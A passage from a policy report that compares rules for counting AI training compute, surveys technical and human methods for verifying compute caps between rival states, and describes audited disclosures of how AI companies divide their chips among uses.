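The difference can be much larger when an analyst has to guess one of the terms. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) estimates the compute for an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100 hours. It assumes 50 percent utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The size and chip-hours match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. For that model, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the short formula with 9 trillion tokens and gets 5.4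 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth as much. Utilisation would have to be about 4 percent for the two to agree, so the chips probably also did work that the formula leaves out. The choice of method matters because the two estimates fall on either side of 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's test for a general-purpose model.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators average them, but they specify the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. The choice hardly matters for the 405B model, since both means are about 4.1 × 10²⁵. For the small model, the geometric mean is 1.9 × 10²³, which is above the Commission's threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.97 × 10²², which is just under it.

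### What belongs in the total

Four documents, written by groups with different interests, set out rules for what to count. The *Issue Brief* is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, and most of its exclusions make the total smaller. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) aim to close loopholes. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and the institute funds the other two. Erben and colleagues were advising the Commission. The Commission's own guidelines matter most in practice because it enforces the AI Act.

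| | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed operations | Leave out | No separate rule | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out if only people learned from them | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Leave out if other models could use the data | Count, unless the data are public | Count |
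| Training a teacher model | No rule | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | No rule | Count | Count | Count |
| Merged models | Count all, if then trained together | Count a shared base once, plus each specialised part | Count all | Count all |
| Number formats | Treat alike | Treat alike, with one exception | Treat alike | No rule |

**Recomputed operations.** To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Doing this throughout a run repeats the forward pass, which adds two operations to every six. The Frontier Model Forum correctly argues that this doesn't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues would count every operation the hardware performed, because developers could exploit any exemption. Their rule also works for an inspector who can observe the chips but not the software.

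Developers try out versions of a model and abandon most of them. The product contains none of the abandoned parameters, but the developer uses what it learned from those versions to build the product. The Commission does not count compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". This exclusion doesn't cover an experiment whose lessons an AI agent learned and applied, so the wording will cause disputes as AI systems take over more of the research.

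**Synthetic data** is training material that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude this computation, because the same data could train other models and an auditor often cannot tell which model produced a text. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities whose computation should be counted.

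In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" and can get much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. They say DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling another of its models, R1, and left the cost of training R1 out of the budget. They had praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting the teacher's training compute, but the final version leaves it out. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, because the teacher may belong to another company that keeps its compute secret, and if ten models learned from the same teacher, its full training compute would be counted ten times.

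In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at its tasks can take far more compute than the parameter updates that follow. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would therefore count the attempts too. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data seems to require the same, although it leaves out the training of separate models that grade the attempts.

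Developers sometimes combine the parameters of several models into one. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all of them. Erben and colleagues make an exception when existing models become parts of a larger one that uses only some of its parts at a time. They count only the largest model's compute, so ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but had seen no evidence of anyone doing it.

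**Number formats.** An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The rules mostly count every operation equally, so an analyst using the hardware method has to know which format the training run used, and a wrong guess can double the estimate. Erben and colleagues make an exception for models that train with one-bit numbers, and suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for them. They based that figure on the energy such models save, not on the number of operations, and it contradicts the rule in their own annex. A developer who used it could report about a fortieth of the usual total.

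The documents also differ on whether to count computation used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a cap doesn't discourage it. Erben and colleagues would allow no such exemption in training, because techniques that make a model safer often also make it more capable. The Commission excludes safety tests, on the grounds that testing does not improve the model.

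### One training run under four sets of rules

Suppose two companies agree not to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and one of them trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the short formula, and full recomputation adds another 2 × 10²⁵. The company had previously trained a private teacher model, which wrote part of the training text. It also abandoned several branches and finished with reinforcement learning.

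Three of the four rule books in the table below appeared earlier in this report. The fourth, from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), would count only pretraining. All figures are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is written as 10.

| Work | Heim and Koessler | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
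| Reinforcement learning | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Text written by the teacher | – | – | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Recomputation | – | – | – | 2.0 |
| Abandoned branches | – | – | – | 1.5 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | – | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **8.0** | **10.5** | **18.0** |

The company complies under two sets of rules and breaks the limit under the other two, and the highest total is three times the lowest. The Frontier Model Forum's brief has no rule for reinforcement learning or synthetic data, so the company could follow it exactly and report any total from 6.0 to 10.5. Under the Commission's rules, the company could bring its total back below the limit, to 8.0, by publishing the teacher's text on the internet. To prevent a similar workaround, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before development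 began.

Casper and colleagues also want developers to file an itemised report, with a description, a calculation and a subtotal for each activity. Rivals could then work out the total under any set of rules, which would at least show whether they disagreed about the facts or only about the definition. But the items would reveal how a company splits its computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

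### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of knowing that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, but providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider can argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains.

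California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Neither duty includes reporting the operation count. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ but, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

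The Commission lets providers choose their method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent and document their assumptions. This is lenient near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, since a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Most models are not that close. *Apertus* (2025) reports a detailed count of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for an open model with 70 billion parameters, which stays below the threshold even with 30 percent added, and Llama 3.1 405B is far above it by either method.

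Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size tolerable because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But under a cap, developers would have good reason to plan their largest runs to finish just below the limit, much as the Soviet Union apparently tested close to the 150-kiloton limit. Many of the runs that mattered would then fall within a 30 percent margin of error.

### Compute as a substitute for capability

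Even a perfect count of training compute would be useful only if compute indicates what a model can do. Heim and Koessler argue that it does, because more compute lowers a model's prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. More capable models can also do more harm. Developers can calculate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. If the training method stays the same, a developer who cuts compute to get under a threshold also gets a weaker model.

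They write that none of the links is perfect, so compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". They recommend using it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, then using capability tests to decide what the developer must do next.

The main objection is that training methods keep improving. Llama 3.1 405B ranked second of 67 tracked models when Meta released it, and now ranks 169th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. Its training compute has not changed, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models now covers models well behind the leaders. Some newer models overtook it by using more compute, but better methods also helped. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters raised its score on a test of school mathematics from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used only about 2 percent of the original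 compute. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent. This was one narrow test, and small models still reason less flexibly across subjects.

Heim and Koessler reply that algorithms improve gradually and that regulators can adjust the threshold. They also distinguish this progress from evasion, because a developer cannot simply decide to have a better algorithm. These points are less reassuring now that AI is speeding up the research, and a cap would give every developer a strong incentive to look for ways to use less compute.

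Reinforcement learning further weakens their case for counting only pretraining. They left out everything after pretraining partly because it was small, usually around 1 percent of pretraining compute and at most about 14 percent for the language models they knew of. A year later, Erben and colleagues estimated that it made up about 20 percent of the total for DeepSeek-R1. Counting pretraining alone no longer makes sense for an agreement between leading developers.

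But adding the later stages to the total doesn't solve the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a stage adds 20 percent to the count but improves the model as much as five times the training compute would, the total won't reflect most of the gain.

These weaknesses matter less for a filter than for a cap. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer goes through an unnecessary evaluation, and the Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A cap has no second stage to correct such errors. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. After three years, a developer that stays under 10²⁶ FLOP can train a model with capabilities that would originally have taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

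The parties could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would first have to agree on how fast methods were improving. Erben and colleagues call the experiments needed to measure this at frontier scale prohibitively expensive. They also point out that better methods are a reason to lower a threshold, while a regulator with limited staff may want to raise it. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. Each revision would also make rivals bargain again, at a time when everyone knew who was ahead.

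Another option is to measure capability more directly. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms. It is a closer guide to risk but much harder to measure. A companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining several benchmarks into a single capability score. But this score is available only after training, and developers could still deflate it.

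Raw compute is probably still the easier number for rivals to accept, partly because they may lose little by accepting it. A developer that expects its methods to improve quickly can agree to a cap and make up for the lost compute within a year or two.

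## Checking a rival's computation without trusting its records or chips

Both estimates of the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B rely on figures that Meta published. A rival government would want evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, assumes that the chip operator may be a government secretly working with all its domestic companies to break the agreement. The inspector may be a government that wants to steal the operator's models, code and data. The paper also assumes that both sides have some of the best hackers in the world.

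Neither the operator nor the inspector can just supply the measuring device. The operator's device could report false figures, and the inspector's could transmit secrets, much as the Soviet government feared that CORRTEX cables would reveal its bomb designs. Examining the device beforehand doesn't solve this. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without changing its layout, in a way that is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review of that work found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

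### Six kinds of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, divides the inspector's job into four checks: that the declared work ran as the operator says, that the declared models have the properties the rules require, that the known data centres did no other work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or stock of chips. A cap on training compute requires every check except the one on models' properties. Even an exact count of the declared runs would not show that a developer had kept to the cap if it were also training an undeclared model.

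Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. They think that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | The inspector may not trust the chips' manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
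| Analogue sensors | Instruments such as power meters estimate total activity, and trusted chips re-run some of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

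Governments could begin with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade the three technical layers until research advances substantially. But human sources are better at revealing a secret training run than at measuring one. An engineer might know about a secret run without knowing whether it used 0.9 or 1.1 times the permitted compute.

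### Re-running parts of a training run

Much of the technical work builds on a plan by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to an AI model. Under the plan, inspectors would check a training run in five steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software copies the model parameters in the chip's memory and calculates a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip stores the hash where the operator can't change it.
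2. The operator keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and periodic copies of the whole model. It gives the inspector hashes of the transcript. These reveal nothing about the contents, but the operator can't alter the transcript later without changing the hashes.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The operator loads the transcript into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside.
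5. The cluster re-runs a few stretches of the training and checks that each ends roughly where the transcript says it should. It can then work out the training compute from the transcript.

The inspector learns whether the run obeyed the rules, but never sees the model or the data.

Random selection keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a forbidden run uses a share x of all the chips, and each of those chips has a probability y of storing an incriminating hash. The chance that s inspections find at least one is

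P = 1 − (1 − xy)^s

If the limit is 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that reaches it and adds the same amount again within 30 days needs about 49,000 H100 chips for the second half, even at full speed. If the world has 10 million such chips, the run uses 0.49 percent of them (x = 0.0049). If each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, a chip has a 95 percent chance of storing at least one in those 30 days (y = 0.95). Inspectors then have to examine about 490 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

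Smaller runs are harder to catch because they use fewer chips. Shavit estimated that enforcing a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP, with chips three times as fast, would require 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. These calculations cover only runs that reach twice the limit, because a hash from the first half of such a run could also have come from a legal run.

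Shavit acknowledged that the cluster can only check for an approximate match, because hardware noise makes two repetitions of the same training run gradually diverge. Other researchers had already fooled similar checks with fabricated transcripts, and Shavit left a secure version for future work. The plan also needs trustworthy software in every chip and a cluster that both governments trust.

Shavit suggested making the chips more trustworthy by using open designs for their security components, such as Google's OpenTitan. Both sides could then study the designs for weaknesses. But they would still have to confirm that the factory followed the designs, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a finished chip with its published design as an unsolved problem.

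### A guard processor beside each chip

Another option, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is to leave the AI chip alone and put a second, secure processor next to it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the processor could save copies of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Tampering with the enclosure around the processor and the AI chip would destroy the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version that erases its secret keys instead, if necessary by permanently blowing fuses.

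Such a device could count FLOP as the chips perform them, without counting any twice, and could prove that certain operations never took place. The inspector would receive only the answers that both sides had agreed to release. Some related proposals would also prevent a large training run from starting until every party had approved it cryptographically. This would partly solve the problem of acceptance, because a developer that disliked the result could not continue training anyway. But it would also let a rival government block large training runs on the country's most valuable computers. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate power, and want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

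### Network taps that neither side has to trust

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. They propose a device for the links between a data centre and the outside world:

1. All traffic in and out passes through the device. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers to which both sides contribute, and sends the packets on at fixed times.
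2. A processor that the inspector trusts calculates hashes of the contents. Only the hashes go to the inspector.
3. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator calculates the same hashes and confirms that no other information left the building.
4. The operator stores the original traffic. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.

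The two sides therefore only need to agree that the optical parts are really made of glass, which they can check with a microscope. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that either side can pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

Random selection keeps the work manageable here too. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 random records gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles.

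Nobody has built the whole device yet. The designers' software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Existing equipment for similar jobs does reach such speeds. The designers also calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could still leak a one-terabyte model past the device in under three days. To prevent this, engineers would have to make the models' outputs exactly reproducible, so that an inspector could check every bit.

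A tap at the edge of a data centre also does not count FLOP. It records what enters and leaves, but most of the traffic in a training run stays inside. Cankaya thinks monitoring training would require sealing off the whole cluster or tapping its much busier internal links, and engineers are still testing whether they can do this cheaply.

### Three clusters and no umpire

The operator still has to open its records somewhere. Cankaya proposes replacing Shavit's jointly trusted cluster with three small clusters inside the operator's data centre, cut off from all other networks. The operator trusts one, the inspector another and a third party the last. Each cluster has different hardware and software. All three re-run the same work from the same records and compare their answers. They release a result only if they agree, and it is kept as short as possible because even a few extra bits could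 carry secrets. Designers of warhead inspection equipment have used a similar principle in instruments that analyse a weapon's radiation but show the inspector only a pass or a fail.

This resembles the metal traders' exchange of assays, except that when the clusters disagree, the result stays in the room and an investigation starts, whereas the traders go to an umpire. An operator that expects a bad result could make its own cluster disagree, which would look suspicious but leave the inspector without a finding. The parties could let any two clusters outvote the third, but the operator might then fear that the inspector and the third party would collude against it. Cankaya treats the question of how to conduct an investigation as partly political and does not try to answer it.

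Some mismatches will be innocent, since chips fail and software has bugs. The parties can't excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, because a cheat could use the same excuse, but the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every one as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants them to measure the normal error rate in trials first and agree on how to escalate an investigation. The nuclear negotiators needed to know the uncertainty of a yield estimate for the same reason.

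Cankaya expects the system to deter cheating without catching every case. It does so if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. This works well for ordinary fraud, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model may value that advantage more than avoiding any penalty it would face, in which case even certain detection would not deter it.

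### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a developer can use one to prove that a particular model produced an output, that each training step followed from the declared data, or that the training had some narrower property.

Proving every step of a large training run is far too expensive. One existing system takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a single passage, and a frontier run trains a much larger model over millions of steps. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

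Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, hope to cut this enormously by proving only random samples of the run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, its starting parameters and its training procedure. It also commits to a maximum number of FLOP.
2. The inspector picks training examples at random, and the developer proves that it performed one full training step on them by the declared procedure.
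3. During the run, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results, while the inspector's network tap makes hashes of the traffic between servers.
4. The inspector picks a training step and some of the numbers calculated in it. The developer repeats the calculation and proves that these numbers follow from the data, parameters and procedure it declared.
5. Each proof carries a running total of FLOP, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the maximum.

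If at least 1 percent of the numbers in a step are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. The inspector learns little more than the model's approximate size and number of layers.

Most of the overhead comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of about 2 to 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, but nobody has measured it at that scale.

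The word "possible" in their title is a forecast. They list 13 open problems and say nobody has yet demonstrated such a proof for backpropagation, the calculation of how each parameter should change, in a model with even a million parameters. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the method. The current design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only part of the network for each token, so it would not fully cover many leading models. It still relies on the inspector's network tap, because without one a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.

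*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower proof, of how well a finished model performs on texts the auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, generating the proof took 131 seconds for the operations it covered, and checking it took less than half a second. These times do not depend on the length of the training run, because the proof does not cover how the developer trained the model. The method could help enforce a limit on capability but not on compute.

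### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on a power cable never touches the operator's data, and every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much this matters. In simplified form, the energy reading leaves room for hidden work of up to

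C_hidden = [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE] / r_min

Here C is the declared number of operations, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used by cooling and other overheads, and r_min is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Suppose an operator declares 10²⁶ operations that use between 0.8 and 1.0 picojoules each, a hidden operation uses at least 0.5 picojoules, and the overheads are known exactly. The operator could then run up to 4 × 10²⁵ additional operations without the energy measurement revealing them. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

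Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on NVIDIA A100 chips and expressed the possible hidden work as a share of what the machine could do in the declared number format:

| Conditions | Hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Upper bound from the power reading | 1.16 |
| Work actually hidden in a test | At least 0.41 |
| Upper bound under the strictest conditions | 0.059 |

The first figure exceeds 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format. To reach 0.059, the inspector needs much more than a meter, including the ability to re-run the declared work under known chip settings. For a cluster with a capacity of 10²⁷ operations, a share of 0.059 would still leave 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained, almost six times the EU's threshold. The calculation also assumes a perfect, tamper-proof meter.

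A meter also counts recomputed operations, which the European Commission's rules exclude, so a developer that honestly followed those rules could appear to be hiding work.

Electrical signals may be better at revealing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity with a small, 168-million-parameter model. A program trained on permitted work flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

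One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at the observed rate, a data centre with a probe on each of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade it. Two earlier systems correctly identified 97 and 98 percent of ordinary workloads, but one of them detected only 43 percent of training under a disguise it had not encountered before.

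The detector also needs a trustworthy baseline, which the inspector has to record on the operator's chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the detector raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake. A corrupted baseline is more dangerous because the detector can then fail to raise an alarm during hidden training. Seismologists made a similar calibration error when they used the Nevada curve for Kazakhstan.

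*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes a shared body for such measurements, modelled on the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. The body would start by using the activity counters already in AI chips. This would be cheap and might suit companies that answer to the same courts. It is flawed between hostile states because the operator controls the chips that produce the readings.

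### What remains to be built

The people working on these tools have given very different estimates of how long they will take:

| Tool | Still missing | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Guard processor | Tamper-proof hardware that both sides trust | Under two years for one version that fits existing chips (Scher and Thiergart); six to ten years for custom chips (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) |
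| Network tap | A working device and tests by expert attackers | A few months for a small team to build a demonstration (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Three clusters | Secure installation, efficient exact re-running and a procedure for disputes | None given (Cankaya) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Solutions to 13 open problems | About 36 months to a deployable proof of concept (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) |
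| Power sensors | Tests on large clusters and against operators who adapt | None given (Kimpson) |

Most of these estimates come from people who want to see the tools built, and much work remains between a demonstration on one server and equipment that two governments would trust. Scher and Thiergart gave their figure for the guard processor in November 2024, and in June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that no technical tool yet existed for checking a developer's claims about training. The field is also small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a May 2026 workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew just over 100 researchers and engineers.

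None of these devices can find a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. To find such sites, Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory and keeping a register of their owners. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. However, hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by then.

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Because chips cannot exceed their peak speed, a complete count would give a ceiling on compute without relying on the operator's records. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days can perform at most 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers, which is below a limit of 10²⁶. With 8-bit numbers they could perform twice as many and exceed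 the limit, so the parties would have to base the permitted number of chips on the fastest format. For a developer with 100,000 chips or more, the ceiling would be far above the limit, and the inspector would still need to know what the chips had been doing.

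## Audited reports of how AI companies divide their computing power

AI companies already track how their chips are used, because managers have to divide the chips among teams. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down, proposed that companies regularly publish this information and let outside auditors check it. It calls the reports verified compute allocation disclosures. The basic version needs only ordinary company logs, not the tamper-resistant hardware that hostile states might insist on, so companies under one government could start quickly.

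### Why a limit on training runs is not enough

Developers improve their models partly by using more compute and partly by finding better methods. Researchers find those methods through many experiments, most of them far smaller than the final training run, so a cap on the size of any single run doesn't stop them. A company that has to wait for permission to train its next model builds up improvements it can't use yet, then applies them all at once. Lifland (2026) calls this a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. While the company waits, others could steal the improvements, and Lifland is particularly worried about China.

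A limit on single training runs can also miss most of a company's recent models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. A cap at that level, which is the threshold in California's current law, would not have restricted those models.

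The evidence that a cap on research compute would work better is mixed. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements in two well-known models and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, which should make a cap more effective over time. But Barnett was doubtful about compute caps on their own, and a cap would do little to limit improvements that need hardly any compute.

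Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is more optimistic. METR had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive, and that allowing for this brings AI's own share below half. The calculation uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

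L^0.55 × K^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the compute available for research.

Lifland also argues that to catch cheating, auditors have to check the declared work and rule out hidden chips, as with a cap on training compute, even when a rule never mentions compute. For instance, a deployment lag would bar a company from using its newest models for its own research for some months. To enforce it, auditors would have to know that no internal workload runs a forbidden model. They would also have to know that the company isn't getting the same help from a competitor's model or from the version of its own model that it sells to customers.

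This argument is convincing for the inventory of chips but less so for the detailed breakdown. Inspectors who enforce a limit on very large runs must know about every cluster, but they don't need to divide all the remaining work into safety and capabilities. Lifland's answer is that slowing the research itself does require the breakdown. A conditional plan would also require it once the condition was met. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would move compute only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, and somebody would then have to confirm that the compute had moved.

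### The method, from log to public report

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company would produce the figures:

1. **Log every workload.** Each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. For research, it also records who owns the job, the code and datasets, and links to any AI agents or other jobs that started it or that it started. For customer requests, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of it later feeds into training.
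2. **Convert the chips to a common unit.** An hour on a newer chip does more work than an hour on an older one, so the company expresses everything in, for example, H100-equivalents.
3. **Sort the work.** AI classifiers and people decide which workloads count as capabilities research. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, such as spare chips and new racks not yet in use.
4. **Publish a summary.** This could happen every two weeks. It gives the overall split, the method, the conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It also describes perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company picks at random in proportion to their compute.
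5. **Have a third-party auditor verify it.**

AI agents now start many jobs themselves, so an auditor needs the links in the log to trace a chain of work back to its purpose. Some customers have contracts under which the company keeps none of their text. The log holds no transcripts for these customers, so the auditor can see how much compute they used but not what they used it for.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a company whose share of computing power devoted to capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent. The 66 percent consists of 64 percent for research and 2 percent for customer requests that feed back into training. A hypothetical company with 650,000 H100s and 300,000 newer chips, each counted as two H100s, shows how the shares translate into GPU-hours. It has the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, which provide 420 million GPU-hours over two weeks (336 hours).

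| Use | Before: share | Before: million GPU-hours | After: share | After: million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 268.8 | 19% | 79.8 |
| Customer requests that feed into training | 2% | 8.4 | 1% | 4.2 |
| Other customer requests | 19% | 79.8 | 51% | 214.2 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 16.8 | 11% | 46.2 |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 16.8 | 11% | 46.2 |
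| Idle | 7% | 29.4 | 7% | 29.4 |

Capabilities work falls from 277.2 million to 84 million GPU-hours. Customers get about 70 percent of the freed compute, and the rest is split equally between misuse checks and non-capabilities research. Under Greenblatt's formula, the cut alone would slow software progress to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58 percent, of its former speed. But AI agents that do research run on the same capped compute, so research labour would probably fall too. If it fell in proportion to the compute, progress would slow to about 30 percent of its former speed.

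In the version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable. A percentage cap also allows more capabilities work as a company buys chips. Once the invented company had 3.3 times as much compute, a 20 percent cap would let it spend as many GPU-hours on capabilities as it did before the cap.

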